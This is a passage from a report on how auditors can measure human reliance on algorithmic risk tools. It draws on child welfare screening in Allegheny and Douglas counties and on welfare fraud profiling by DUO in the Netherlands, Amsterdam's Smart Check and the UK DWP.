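| 85% | 90% | 5 points | 50 |
| 30% | 90% | 60 points | 600 |

The override rate is 10% in both rows, but the tool caused few of the suspensions in the first row and most of them in the second.

Override rates can also change when influence doesn't. If the developers restricted the tool to obvious cases, officers would override it less often without having become more deferential. Requiring officers to get a manager's approval before departing from a recommendation would also lower the rate, even if they trusted the tool no more than before.

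The rate at which officers follow recommendations is more useful for deciding where to investigate. If one officer has followed 2,000 recommendations in a row while colleagues override one in ten, an auditor should read some of that officer's files.

### Why agreement is not influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, measured how far clinicians moved towards an AI system's answer, as well as how often they ended up agreeing with it. They used four studies in which 330 clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their influence index is

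A(final decision, AI) − A(first decision, AI)

where A is the level of agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce. An index of zero means that clinicians agreed with the AI no more after seeing its answer than before.

Two of the studies had almost the same level of agreement but very different levels of influence:

| | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
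| Diagnoses that clinicians changed | 6% | 24% |
| Influence index | 0 | 0.27 |

The radiologists who read the MRI scans were about as accurate as the AI before they saw its answers (79% against 80%), and they rarely changed their diagnoses afterwards. An auditor who had only their final diagnoses could have mistaken this similar accuracy for reliance on the AI. The X-ray figures are rough because they come from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images.

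The index doesn't show whether the influence was good, so Campagner and colleagues measured that separately. The AI's help doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis in the X-ray study and barely changed them in the MRI study.

Few agencies could calculate this index from their existing records, because it needs a first judgement that the reviewer wrote down before seeing the AI output. Like the count of revisions in the study of veterinary radiologists, the index may understate the AI's influence in ordinary work.

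### What review times can show

Very short reviews can show that a human added almost nothing to the decision. The American news organisation ProPublica obtained documents from the health insurer Cigna about a program that helped its doctors reject claims for payment. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of work for 300,000 denials. The average could hide only a few careful reviews, because ten minutes on one claim in every thousand would have taken half of that time. For comparison, Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group.

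Cigna said the system let it pay providers quickly and gave its medical directors more time for complex reviews, according to a broadcast transcript from OPB. It also said that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used providers in its network. These statements don't suggest that a doctor examined each claim. However, the review times don't show that the denials were wrong, since a program can correctly identify a treatment that a policy doesn't cover.

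Review times of several minutes are harder to interpret. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) timed teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, as they decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams took 12 minutes per report on average, with a range of 1 to 40. The few reports that took under five minutes were clear-cut, for example because the family had no previous contact with the authorities and the allegation was plainly too minor to act on. An auditor who treated fast decisions as a sign of deference to the score would have picked out the cases where the teams least needed one.

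A long review time proves little, because an officer may leave a file open over lunch. The most informative comparison is between the review time and the least time anyone would need to read the evidence. If an officer decides a claim in 40 seconds and the file contains 30 pages of bank statements, the officer can't have read them all.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

A cut-off can supply a comparison that nobody planned, because cases just above and just below it have almost the same score. In the benefits office, an auditor can compare the 50 claims just above the cut-off each month with the 50 just below it. Over a year, that gives 600 claims on each side:

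| Rank | Claims | Payments changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 951 to 1,000 | 600 | 96 | 16% |
| 1,001 to 1,050 | 600 | 6 | 1% |

The six changes below the cut-off happened without a review, perhaps because claimants reported their own mistakes. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 18. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

The comparison relies on the two groups being alike apart from selection, but they are never exactly alike because the risk score falls steadily down the list. That hardly matters here, since few payments on either side would have changed without a review. It matters more for an outcome that often happens without one, such as a claimant losing a job. The auditor can then use a narrower band, although this makes the result less precise. With only 10 claims a month on each side, the interval in this example would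 run from about 8 to 22 points. Alternatively, the auditor can fit a trend line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

The 15-point effect of being selected for review applies only to claims near the cut-off. Claims at the top of the list contain more errors, so a review would change more of them, while claims around 5,000th place contain hardly any. So multiplying 15% by 1,000 would not give the number of payments that selection changes each month.

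The 15 points also don't measure how the score affects an officer. The claims ranked 1,000th and 1,001st have nearly the same score, but only one of them has an officer. A changed payment may also be a mistake, so the auditor would have to recheck some of the 96.

To learn how a score affects reviewers, an auditor needs a cut-off where the reviewer sees every case and only the display changes. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that nearly meets this condition. The tool helps staff on the child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. For most reports, staff see a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, they see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead. Investigation then becomes the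 default, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A comparison at that cut-off would measure the combined effect of the notice, the default and the approval rule. It would also need the model's underlying probabilities, because families with whole-number scores of 17 and 18 can be quite different.

### How to spot manipulation

A cut-off comparison fails if people can choose which side a case falls on. Suppose another office reviews every claim with a score of 0.60 or more, and staff who want to avoid a review can re-enter a claimant's working hours until the score drops. The auditor can look for this by counting claims in narrow bands:

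| Score | 0.57–0.58 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.61–0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 310 | 300 | 410 | 170 | 270 |

The surrounding bands suggest that about 290 claims should fall just below the cut-off and 280 just above it. There are 120 more than expected below and 110 fewer above, so staff have probably moved more than 100 claims from above the cut-off to below it. Those claims may differ from the rest, perhaps because staff did favours for people they knew or spared claimants who seemed vulnerable. The groups on either side would then no longer be comparable.

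Counting claims near the cut-off doesn't work in the invented benefits office, because ranking always puts exactly 50 claims in the 50 places below it. If someone moves one claim down, another moves up. The auditor should instead compare facts that nobody could have changed after seeing the score, such as the claimant's age or past overpayments. If 30% of claimants just above the cut-off had a past overpayment and only 12% of those just below did, something other than chance probably determined which side they fell on. The log may also show that someone edited a claim shortly before the office drew up its list.

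Claimants are less likely to manipulate their scores around this cut-off, because nobody knows in advance what score the 1,000th claim will have. The exemption for claims under £50 a month is easier to exploit. A cluster of claims at £49 would be suspicious, though it might have an innocent cause, such as a standard payment of £49.

Auditors can also check the method by repeating the comparison where there is no cut-off, for example between claims just above and just below 900th place. A large jump there would suggest that the method is measuring something other than the effect of selection.

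### What a faulty score revealed

A technical fault can create a comparison that would be unethical to create on purpose. Allegheny County's screening tool, launched in August 2016, uses a family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were right or nearly right.

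In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool labelled as mandatory investigations, but only 57% of those it labelled that way by mistake.

Staff were particularly good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

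De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff had heard the allegation and could still see the correct records in the county's data system. These staff had also done the job before the tool existed. Staff who had always worked with a score, or who relied on a summary with the same gaps, might have missed more of the errors.

These figures show that staff did not follow the tool blindly, but they don't measure its influence. Cases with a mistaken mandatory label were generally less risky than cases with a correct one, so staff would probably have investigated fewer of them even without the label. It is better to compare cases that should all have had the label but showed different scores. Staff investigated about the same share of these whatever the score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

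That may not mean the displayed score had little effect on serious cases, because the fault did not affect families at random. It replaced real entries with zeros, so a score could fall a long way only if the family had a substantial history. Staff could see that history in the data system and might have investigated those families whatever the score.

A comparison is better when an accident unrelated to the case determines whether staff see the AI's output. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found such an accident in a large US county, where a technical limit meant that staff could see a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. An auditor would still have to check whether the two sessions handled similar reports, since the morning session might, for instance, handle all the overnight reports.

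Planted errors produce the same kind of evidence as a faulty score, with the advantage that the auditor chooses which cases contain them.

### Comparing decisions before and after a launch

The most obvious substitute for a trial is to compare decisions made before and after the AI system arrived. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which earlier cases the tool would have labelled as mandatory. Staff had investigated 58% of those cases, and they investigated 71% of the cases labelled as mandatory after the launch. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, so staff had changed which families they investigated without investigating more overall.

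If nothing else had changed, the tool's influence on the highest-risk cases would be 13 percentage points. The override rate alone would not have shown this, because it doesn't include the 58% that staff were already investigating.

The weakness is that other changes, such as a new manager, a child's death in the news or a different mix of reports, could also alter decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in the county's policies or in the types of call around the launch. The rate also jumped in the month the tool was introduced, so a gradual trend is a less likely explanation.

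Even so, the 13-point rise in investigations of the most serious cases is hard to explain if, as the evidence from the faulty scores suggests, the displayed score made little difference to them. The records don't show why the rise happened. Perhaps the launch led staff to look more carefully at every family's history, which would have helped even when a score was wrong. Or perhaps the score did matter, but not for families whose long histories made the risk obvious.

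A before-and-after result can also come from a change in how researchers count cases. An early analysis of Allegheny's records found that investigation rates rose by about 10 percentage points after the launch. The county then supplied corrected data and a better way to exclude families whose cases were already open. When Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, the rise disappeared. The investigation rate went from 50.5% to 50.2% for Black children and from 42.7% to 43.1% for white children.

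An auditor can make the comparison stronger by adding cases that the AI system could not have affected. The estimate is then

(after − before, for cases with the AI) − (after − before, for cases without it)

This is called difference-in-differences. A general change, such as a rise in poverty, cancels out if it affects both groups equally. The method fails if something other than the tool affects only one group, such as extra training for the staff who use it.

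Comparing many places helps rule out local explanations, such as a new manager in one county. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. Counties that adopt a tool may still differ from those that don't.

### Did the Allegheny tool widen the racial gap?

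Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded that staff in Allegheny County reduced a racial disparity in the algorithm, while Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that the algorithm reduced a racial disparity among staff. Both can be right because they compared the county's actual decisions with different alternatives.

The figures from Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data are:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
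|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row is simulated because the tool never decided anything by itself. The researchers used the stored scores and assumed that the county would have investigated every child in the high-risk group. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise "purely theoretical" because the county did not design the tool to work without people. The score also leaves out the new allegation, which any real replacement for staff would have to consider.

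The size of the simulated gap depends heavily on the cut-off. The simulated rule would have investigated 58% of all children, far more than staff did. The county probably could not have carried out that many investigations, so the 17.9-point gap is not an estimate of what would have happened if the county had removed its staff. If the rule had investigated only children with the mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. Both gaps are wider than the one staff produced, so the scores alone would have been more unequal at either cut-off.

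The simulation is even weaker evidence about whether the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis supports a clear conclusion either way.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made after the tool's launch with those staff made before it, a comparison that matters more to an agency choosing whether to keep such a tool. They used 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to September 2019. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch. Among the highest-risk reports, it narrowed by 6.0 points, about two thirds of the earlier gap in that group.

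Most of those high-risk reports fell under the rule that made investigation the default, so the rule may have mattered more than the score. An agency that copied the tool without the rule might not get the same result.

A narrower gap would not be an improvement if it came from staff overlooking more Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked how often staff declined to investigate a report and a child then entered foster care within six months. These cases fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of the others. The larger proportional fall among white children suggests that the tool led staff to investigate some high-risk white families they would previously have missed.

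The gap in foster care placements also narrowed, by 1.7 points. For this estimate, the researchers used abuse reports as the comparison group, because state law requires the county to investigate all of them whatever the score. The result is less certain than the one for investigations, because its 95% interval ranges from a reduction of about 3.5 points to almost no change.

The main result also calls for caution. In the yearly figures, the overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, and only the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. That may partly explain why Stapleton and colleagues' simpler comparison shows a fall of less than one point, though they also counted children instead of reports and covered a shorter period. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and disclose an interest in a data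 consultancy. These ties don't invalidate the analysis, but an independent team should repeat it.

Together, the studies suggest that staff using the tool made more equal decisions than the scores alone would have produced, and probably somewhat more equal decisions than staff made before they had it. The evidence for an improvement is strongest for high-risk reports. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for this with the method from the Michigan foster care study, but screeners in Allegheny do not seem to get their cases at random, so the researchers could estimate only a range. They estimated that the part of the gap not explained by risk fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7.

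### What caseworkers said about their scores

None of these figures show what people thought when they saw a score. Eiermann and colleagues had unusually direct evidence from verbatim transcripts of the Douglas County meetings, which covered 207 reports. For a randomly chosen subset of reports, caseworkers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score.

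The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the predicted percentage of children entering care at each score, which would have given a 12 some meaning, but they discussed only the score.

Caseworkers simply noted the agreement when an extreme score matched their decision. When it didn't, they usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it missed the context. Some of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new allegation, but others were guesses, because few caseworkers knew how the model worked.

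Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports for which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it took another look at injuries it could not explain. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to ask colleagues to add a new allegation of sexual abuse to an open investigation.

An auditor with only the scores and decisions would have missed most of this. When a team investigated a family with a score of 19, the records would show agreement with the tool, although the team had decided before looking at the score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant statistical relationship between scores and decisions, and took this as further evidence that scores seldom changed minds. This evidence is weaker than the transcripts, because a score that everyone ignored could still match their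 decisions if both reflected the same risks, and an average across all scores can hide an effect at the extremes.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County whose results fit the transcripts. Giving supervisors a risk score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for those at lower risk. An auditor should therefore estimate influence separately for high, middle and low scores, because an average could make a strong effect on a few families look like a weak effect on everyone.

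The Douglas County transcripts come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The transcripts also capture only what people said aloud. A caseworker who told colleagues that a score hadn't changed her mind may have been right, but a high score could still have made her more worried about the next report from the same family.

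## Published audits of welfare fraud checks

The researchers who studied child protection in Allegheny and Douglas counties had scores, decisions and transcripts of meetings. People who audit a government's fraud checks often have less, because they depend on what the agency has kept and will share. Three European systems that pick people for investigation show how much this matters: the Dutch checks on student grants, Amsterdam's Smart Check for welfare applications, and the British models for Universal Credit.

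### How the Dutch student grant checks worked

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave students who lived away from their parents up to about €2,000 a year more than those who lived at home. Some students claimed the higher grant without moving out. To find them, DUO gave every recipient a risk score based on three criteria, with higher scores for younger students, students on vocational courses and students registered close to their parents. The scoring used fixed rules and no machine learning, but like an AI system, it selected which cases people would examine.

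Staff then did a desk check on the students with the highest scores, looking up details such as who else lived at the address. They exempted some groups, including students in student houses and those with a child. Outside inspectors visited the students staff picked, and DUO employees used the inspectors' reports to decide whether each student lived at the address. Students who did not live there had to repay the difference and could be fined up to half that amount, or all of it for a second offence. Students could file an objection with DUO and then appeal to a court.

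PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a consultancy's investigation for the education ministry, reports how many students remained after each stage in 2017. For every 100,000 students with the grant, its percentages give roughly these numbers:

| Stage | Who decides | Students remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | Software | 2,000 |
| Desk check | DUO staff | 720 |
| Finding of misuse after a visit | DUO staff, advised by inspectors | 290 |

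The first public evidence of a disparity came from court cases, the last stage of this process. In June 2023 journalists published a survey of lawyers who had defended students. *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (Erasmus Magazine, 2023) reports that 32 lawyers described 376 cases and said that 367 of them involved a student with a migration background. DUO lost one case in four.

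Those figures covered only students who went to court and whose lawyers replied, so they could not show where the disparity began. The minister hired PwC to investigate the whole process, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

### Auditing without data on migration background

DUO did not record students' migration background. Algorithm Audit asked the national statistics office to add it, but the data did not arrive in time for its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Algorithm Audit considered using statistics for postcode areas instead, but rejected them as methodologically unsound.

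It therefore compared students' risk scores with their chances of a home visit. In 2014, students registered 0 km from their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score, but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. For those up to a kilometre away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. This was probably because DUO had told staff to look out for students living near their parents, so distance counted a second time after the profile had already raised those students' scores.

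The comparison may overstate the staff's contribution. Staff worked from the highest score downwards, and with a cut-off, a score 3.7 times the average can lead to far more than 3.7 times the visits even if staff add nothing. Comparing students with similar scores who had all reached the desk check would have isolated the staff's contribution better.

PwC did use neighbourhoods, dividing students by whether at least 40% of the residents in their neighbourhood had a migration background. About a quarter of students lived in such neighbourhoods. In 2017 they made up 40% of the students whom staff picked for a visit at the desk check and 31% of those they did not pick. Staff picked 36% of the students they checked, so they must have picked about 42% of those from these neighbourhoods and 33% of the others.

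The second rate is 0.78 times the first, which is below the American 0.80 rule of thumb that PwC used. The desk check fell below 0.80 in every year PwC examined. The risk profile did so in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and the decision after the visit did so only in 2014.

PwC therefore put most emphasis on the desk check, but the profile appears to have mattered too. In PwC's figures, students from these neighbourhoods were about 25% of all recipients, 34% of those who reached the desk check and 40% of those picked for a visit. By this rough calculation, the profile raised their share by about 9 percentage points and staff at the desk check raised it by another 6.

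PwC found plausible causes at both stages. Adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to live much closer to their parents than other young people do, so the distance criterion raised their scores. Students without a migration background are more likely to live in student houses, which DUO exempted. Staff could also see students' names. But the instructions did not explain how to weigh the facts of a case, and PwC could not reproduce the selections, so neither audit could measure how much each cause contributed.

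### What better data changed

In spring 2024 the statistics office supplied counts of students by migration background, covering more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022. The auditors could then compare groups at each stage without DUO receiving a list of students' origins.

Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*, the published code and findings of the follow-up, concludes that both the risk profile and the process as a whole were biased against students with a non-European migration background. The Dutch Ministry of Education's briefing *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer* adds that the bias looked stronger than PwC's work had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits.

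Comparing visit rates by neighbourhood is likely to understate the gap between students with and without a migration background. For example, an agency might visit 6% of students with a migration background and 2% of the others. If 60% of students in one set of neighbourhoods have a migration background and 10% in another, the visit rates for the two sets are 4.4% and 2.4%. The neighbourhood rates then differ less than twofold, although students with a migration background are visited at three times the rate of the others. PwC had warned that dividing the students in other ways might produce a different emphasis.

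Even the better data did not show whether students in different groups misused the grant at different rates. The Dutch Ministry of Education told parliament that "bias" in these audits meant a significant departure from the demographic mix of everyone who received the grant. This is different from unwarranted disparity, which can be measured only by comparing students who had all followed the rules.

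DUO's own random checks could have supplied that comparison if they had been larger. DUO checked 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases. These were about 14 and 11 students, far too few to compare groups. Algorithm Audit also found no consistent support in these samples for using age or type of education as criteria.

The Dutch data protection authority ruled DUO's algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful because it found no objective justification for the criteria, the technology magazine Computable reports. An agency that selects people by such criteria needs evidence that they work, but DUO had based them largely on its staff's experience and common sense.

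### The case for selecting students

Home visits confirmed misuse by 38.9% of the students DUO selected in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, roughly ten times the rate in the random samples. With 1,500 visits a year, about the number DUO made in later years, a 35% rate would produce around 525 findings, compared with 57 under random selection. Random selection would also have sent inspectors to more than 1,400 students who had done nothing wrong, instead of about 975.

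This is a serious argument for selection, but the 35% to 39% combines the effects of the profile, the desk check and the visits, so it does not show that the profile itself was effective. PwC also saw a problem in the number of innocent students visited. Between 2012 and 2023, 69% of those selected for further investigation had not misused the grant, and DUO did not change its method in response.

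The checks also found only a small part of the misuse. In 2017 the process identified about 290 students per 100,000, while that year's random sample suggests 3,800 per 100,000 were misusing the grant. The estimated recall of the whole pipeline is therefore about 8%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 14% because the sample contained only 11 cases of misuse. DUO and the ministry hoped the visits would also deter other students, but the records could not show whether they did.

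### Why appeals did not reveal the problem

The criteria had appeared in letters to parliament and in court judgments since 2012, yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, lawyers or journalists had warned DUO about bias before 2023. Court cases were usually about where the student lived rather than why DUO had selected them. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) criticises the lack of any judicial investigation into discrimination.

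DUO also handled objections on paper, which made it hard to look for patterns. Staff searched eleven years of objections and appeals by hand and found two that raised profiling or the selection method.

Officials had seen earlier signs. PwC found a document from February 2010 noting that the selection mainly covered vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. The progress reports to parliament left this out. In 2013, DUO staff recorded "a certain bias" in the outside inspectors' reports.

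DUO stopped using the profile in June 2023 and switched to random checks, which can include students in student houses. In March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination but noted that the investigations had found no direct discrimination. In November 2024 the government announced €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. A state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

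### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of failure by testing Smart Check for bias before launching it. The city trained the system on past applications for social assistance to predict, from 15 pieces of information, which new ones needed further investigation. An employee in the enforcement department examined the applications it flagged.

Early tests showed that the model unfairly flagged migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's blog post. None of the 15 inputs was a sensitive characteristic, so the model must have picked up the differences indirectly. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less. The City of Amsterdam then listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, citing an analysis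 that covered characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

When the city ran the corrected model on live applications, it found bias again. In its summary of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the Rainforest Journalism Fund mentions bias against women. The Digital Speaker adds that the model now also unfairly flagged Dutch nationals, so the correction seems to have shifted the bias from one set of groups to another. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective, and scrapped it.

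Reweighting can balance a model's results for one set of applications but not the next, so a developer cannot treat fairness as a fixed property of the model. Suppose a model flags many migrants because it gives a lot of weight to recent changes of address. Reweighting makes it rely less on addresses and more on irregular earnings, which in this example are more common among women. The two effects might cancel out in the old data, but they would no longer do so if more women with irregular earnings applied the following year.

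Past data also have the selective labels problem, so a model can look fair on investigated applications and still treat other applicants unfairly. A live pilot includes everyone who applies, although the city would still have to check some unflagged applications.

The pilot also tested whether Smart Check was useful in practice. According to the register entry, the city planned to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. A permanent launch depended on the result, so Amsterdam could stop before the system came into routine use.

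### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's DWP has used its advances model on far more people. It paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, to new Universal Credit claimants in the year to March 2025, according to its fairness assessment.

For several years the public knew little about how the model treated different groups. DWP told Parliament that its internal analysis raised no immediate concerns, but did not publish the results. Public Law Project criticised this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, and later obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP still maintained that there were "no immediate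 concerns of unfair treatment".

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The result was the fairness assessment of July 2025, in which DWP weighs the measured disparities against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to claimants, and judges the model a reasonable and proportionate control. Civil Service World reports that the model referred non-UK nationals more often, that DWP planned to recalibrate it, and that Amnesty International called DWP's claims untestable.

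Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the DWP's head of Universal Credit, who defended some disparity as unavoidable by saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". That may justify different selection rates, but not an unwarranted disparity between honest claimants.

In August 2026 the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported on the model after visiting DWP and seeing classified information. It was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model and that DWP had safeguards against unequal treatment, but it could not publish the evidence.

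A system that does not use nationality can still refer people of some nationalities more often than others. DUO's profile did not use migration background either, but it produced a disparity through distance, age and education. The IMA's finding rules out one cause of the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals. An outsider cannot tell from it what the cause is, or whether the extra referrals were justified.

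DWP justifies the model by its threefold advantage over random referrals, but how much fraud the model misses is much less clear. In its letter to MPs about the model's savings, which averaged less than £1.7 million a year, DWP estimated that between £0 and £60 million of fraud in advances got through in 2024–25. Depending on the true figure, the model caught anywhere from under 3% to all of the fraud that the other controls missed.

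### "A human decides"

*NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, UKAuthority's account of a National Audit Office report, notes that DWP's main defence is that staff make every decision.

The review is still a burden for the claimant, and human review does not always reduce disparities. In the Dutch checks, staff widened the gap that the profile had created.

The defence can also make it harder to get figures. In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff upheld, and how both rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

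The word "directly" allows the reply to be accurate, because staff review the referrals first, even though the advances model determines which people face an extra check. A question about how many requests the model had referred "for review by staff" would have been harder to answer this way.

### The live test for Targeted Case Reviews

The reply also listed Targeted Case Reviews among DWP's measures against fraud and error. In these reviews, staff check whether an existing Universal Credit claim is correct. The following month, DWP disclosed a limited live test of an AI model that helps choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will still make all the decisions, and that researchers warn the model could disadvantage some claimants.

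The test could eventually affect many people. DWP carried out 1.15 million of these reviews from August 2022 and saved £581 million, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary report. That is about £500 per review.

CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* explains that DWP has used automation and data matching to find cases, and that it estimates about 30% of reviewed claims turn out to be incorrect. If 30% of the claims a model selected were also incorrect, the model would add nothing to DWP's existing method, however much better it was than random selection. If 40% were incorrect, DWP could find the same number of incorrect claims with a quarter fewer reviews, and spare many people with correct claims from review.

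To find out whether that improvement was fair, DWP would have to compare reviews of correct claims between groups under both methods. Claimants cannot make this comparison themselves. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. Such interviews can show how much of people's time a review takes and how much it worries them, but claimants who don't know why DWP picked them cannot explain the selection.

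### What each kind of access made possible

| What the auditors could see | What they could conclude | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| DUO: risk scores and visits | Students near their parents got more visits than their scores implied | Migration background |
| DUO: neighbourhoods, documents and interviews | The gap widened at the desk check | Individual backgrounds and staff's reasons |
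| DUO: counts by migration background | The risk profile was biased too | Whether misuse differed between groups |
| Amsterdam: versions of the model and live results | Bias reappeared after the correction | The truth about applications nobody investigated |
| DWP: internal documents | Disparities existed for several groups | The model and the data behind the results |
| DWP: a classified briefing | Nationality was not a risk factor | Nothing specified, but readers cannot check the evidence |

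The data an agency gives its auditors can be wrong. Algorithm Audit had to correct an earlier version of its report because DUO's data team had mixed records from 2013 and 2018 into files that should have covered single days in 2014 and 2019. PwC noticed that its files did not match DUO's totals and had to ask for new files. An auditor who had received only a finished table would probably not have caught either mistake.

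Amsterdam gave outsiders the most material to examine. In response to a public records request, the city released several versions of Smart Check and data on how the system had evaluated real applicants, according to the investigation as republished by the Pulitzer Center. The reporters could therefore check the city's account of its own failure.

DWP has resisted this kind of openness. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The usual argument for secrecy is that fraudsters could learn to avoid detection. In the Netherlands, DUO's selected checks still found misuse in 35% of cases seven years after its criteria became public, which is some evidence against that argument. But few students probably read letters to parliament, and it is harder to fake a distance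 from one's parents than an answer on a form. DWP could reduce the risk by publishing selection and error rates for each group without revealing which facts raise a claimant's score.
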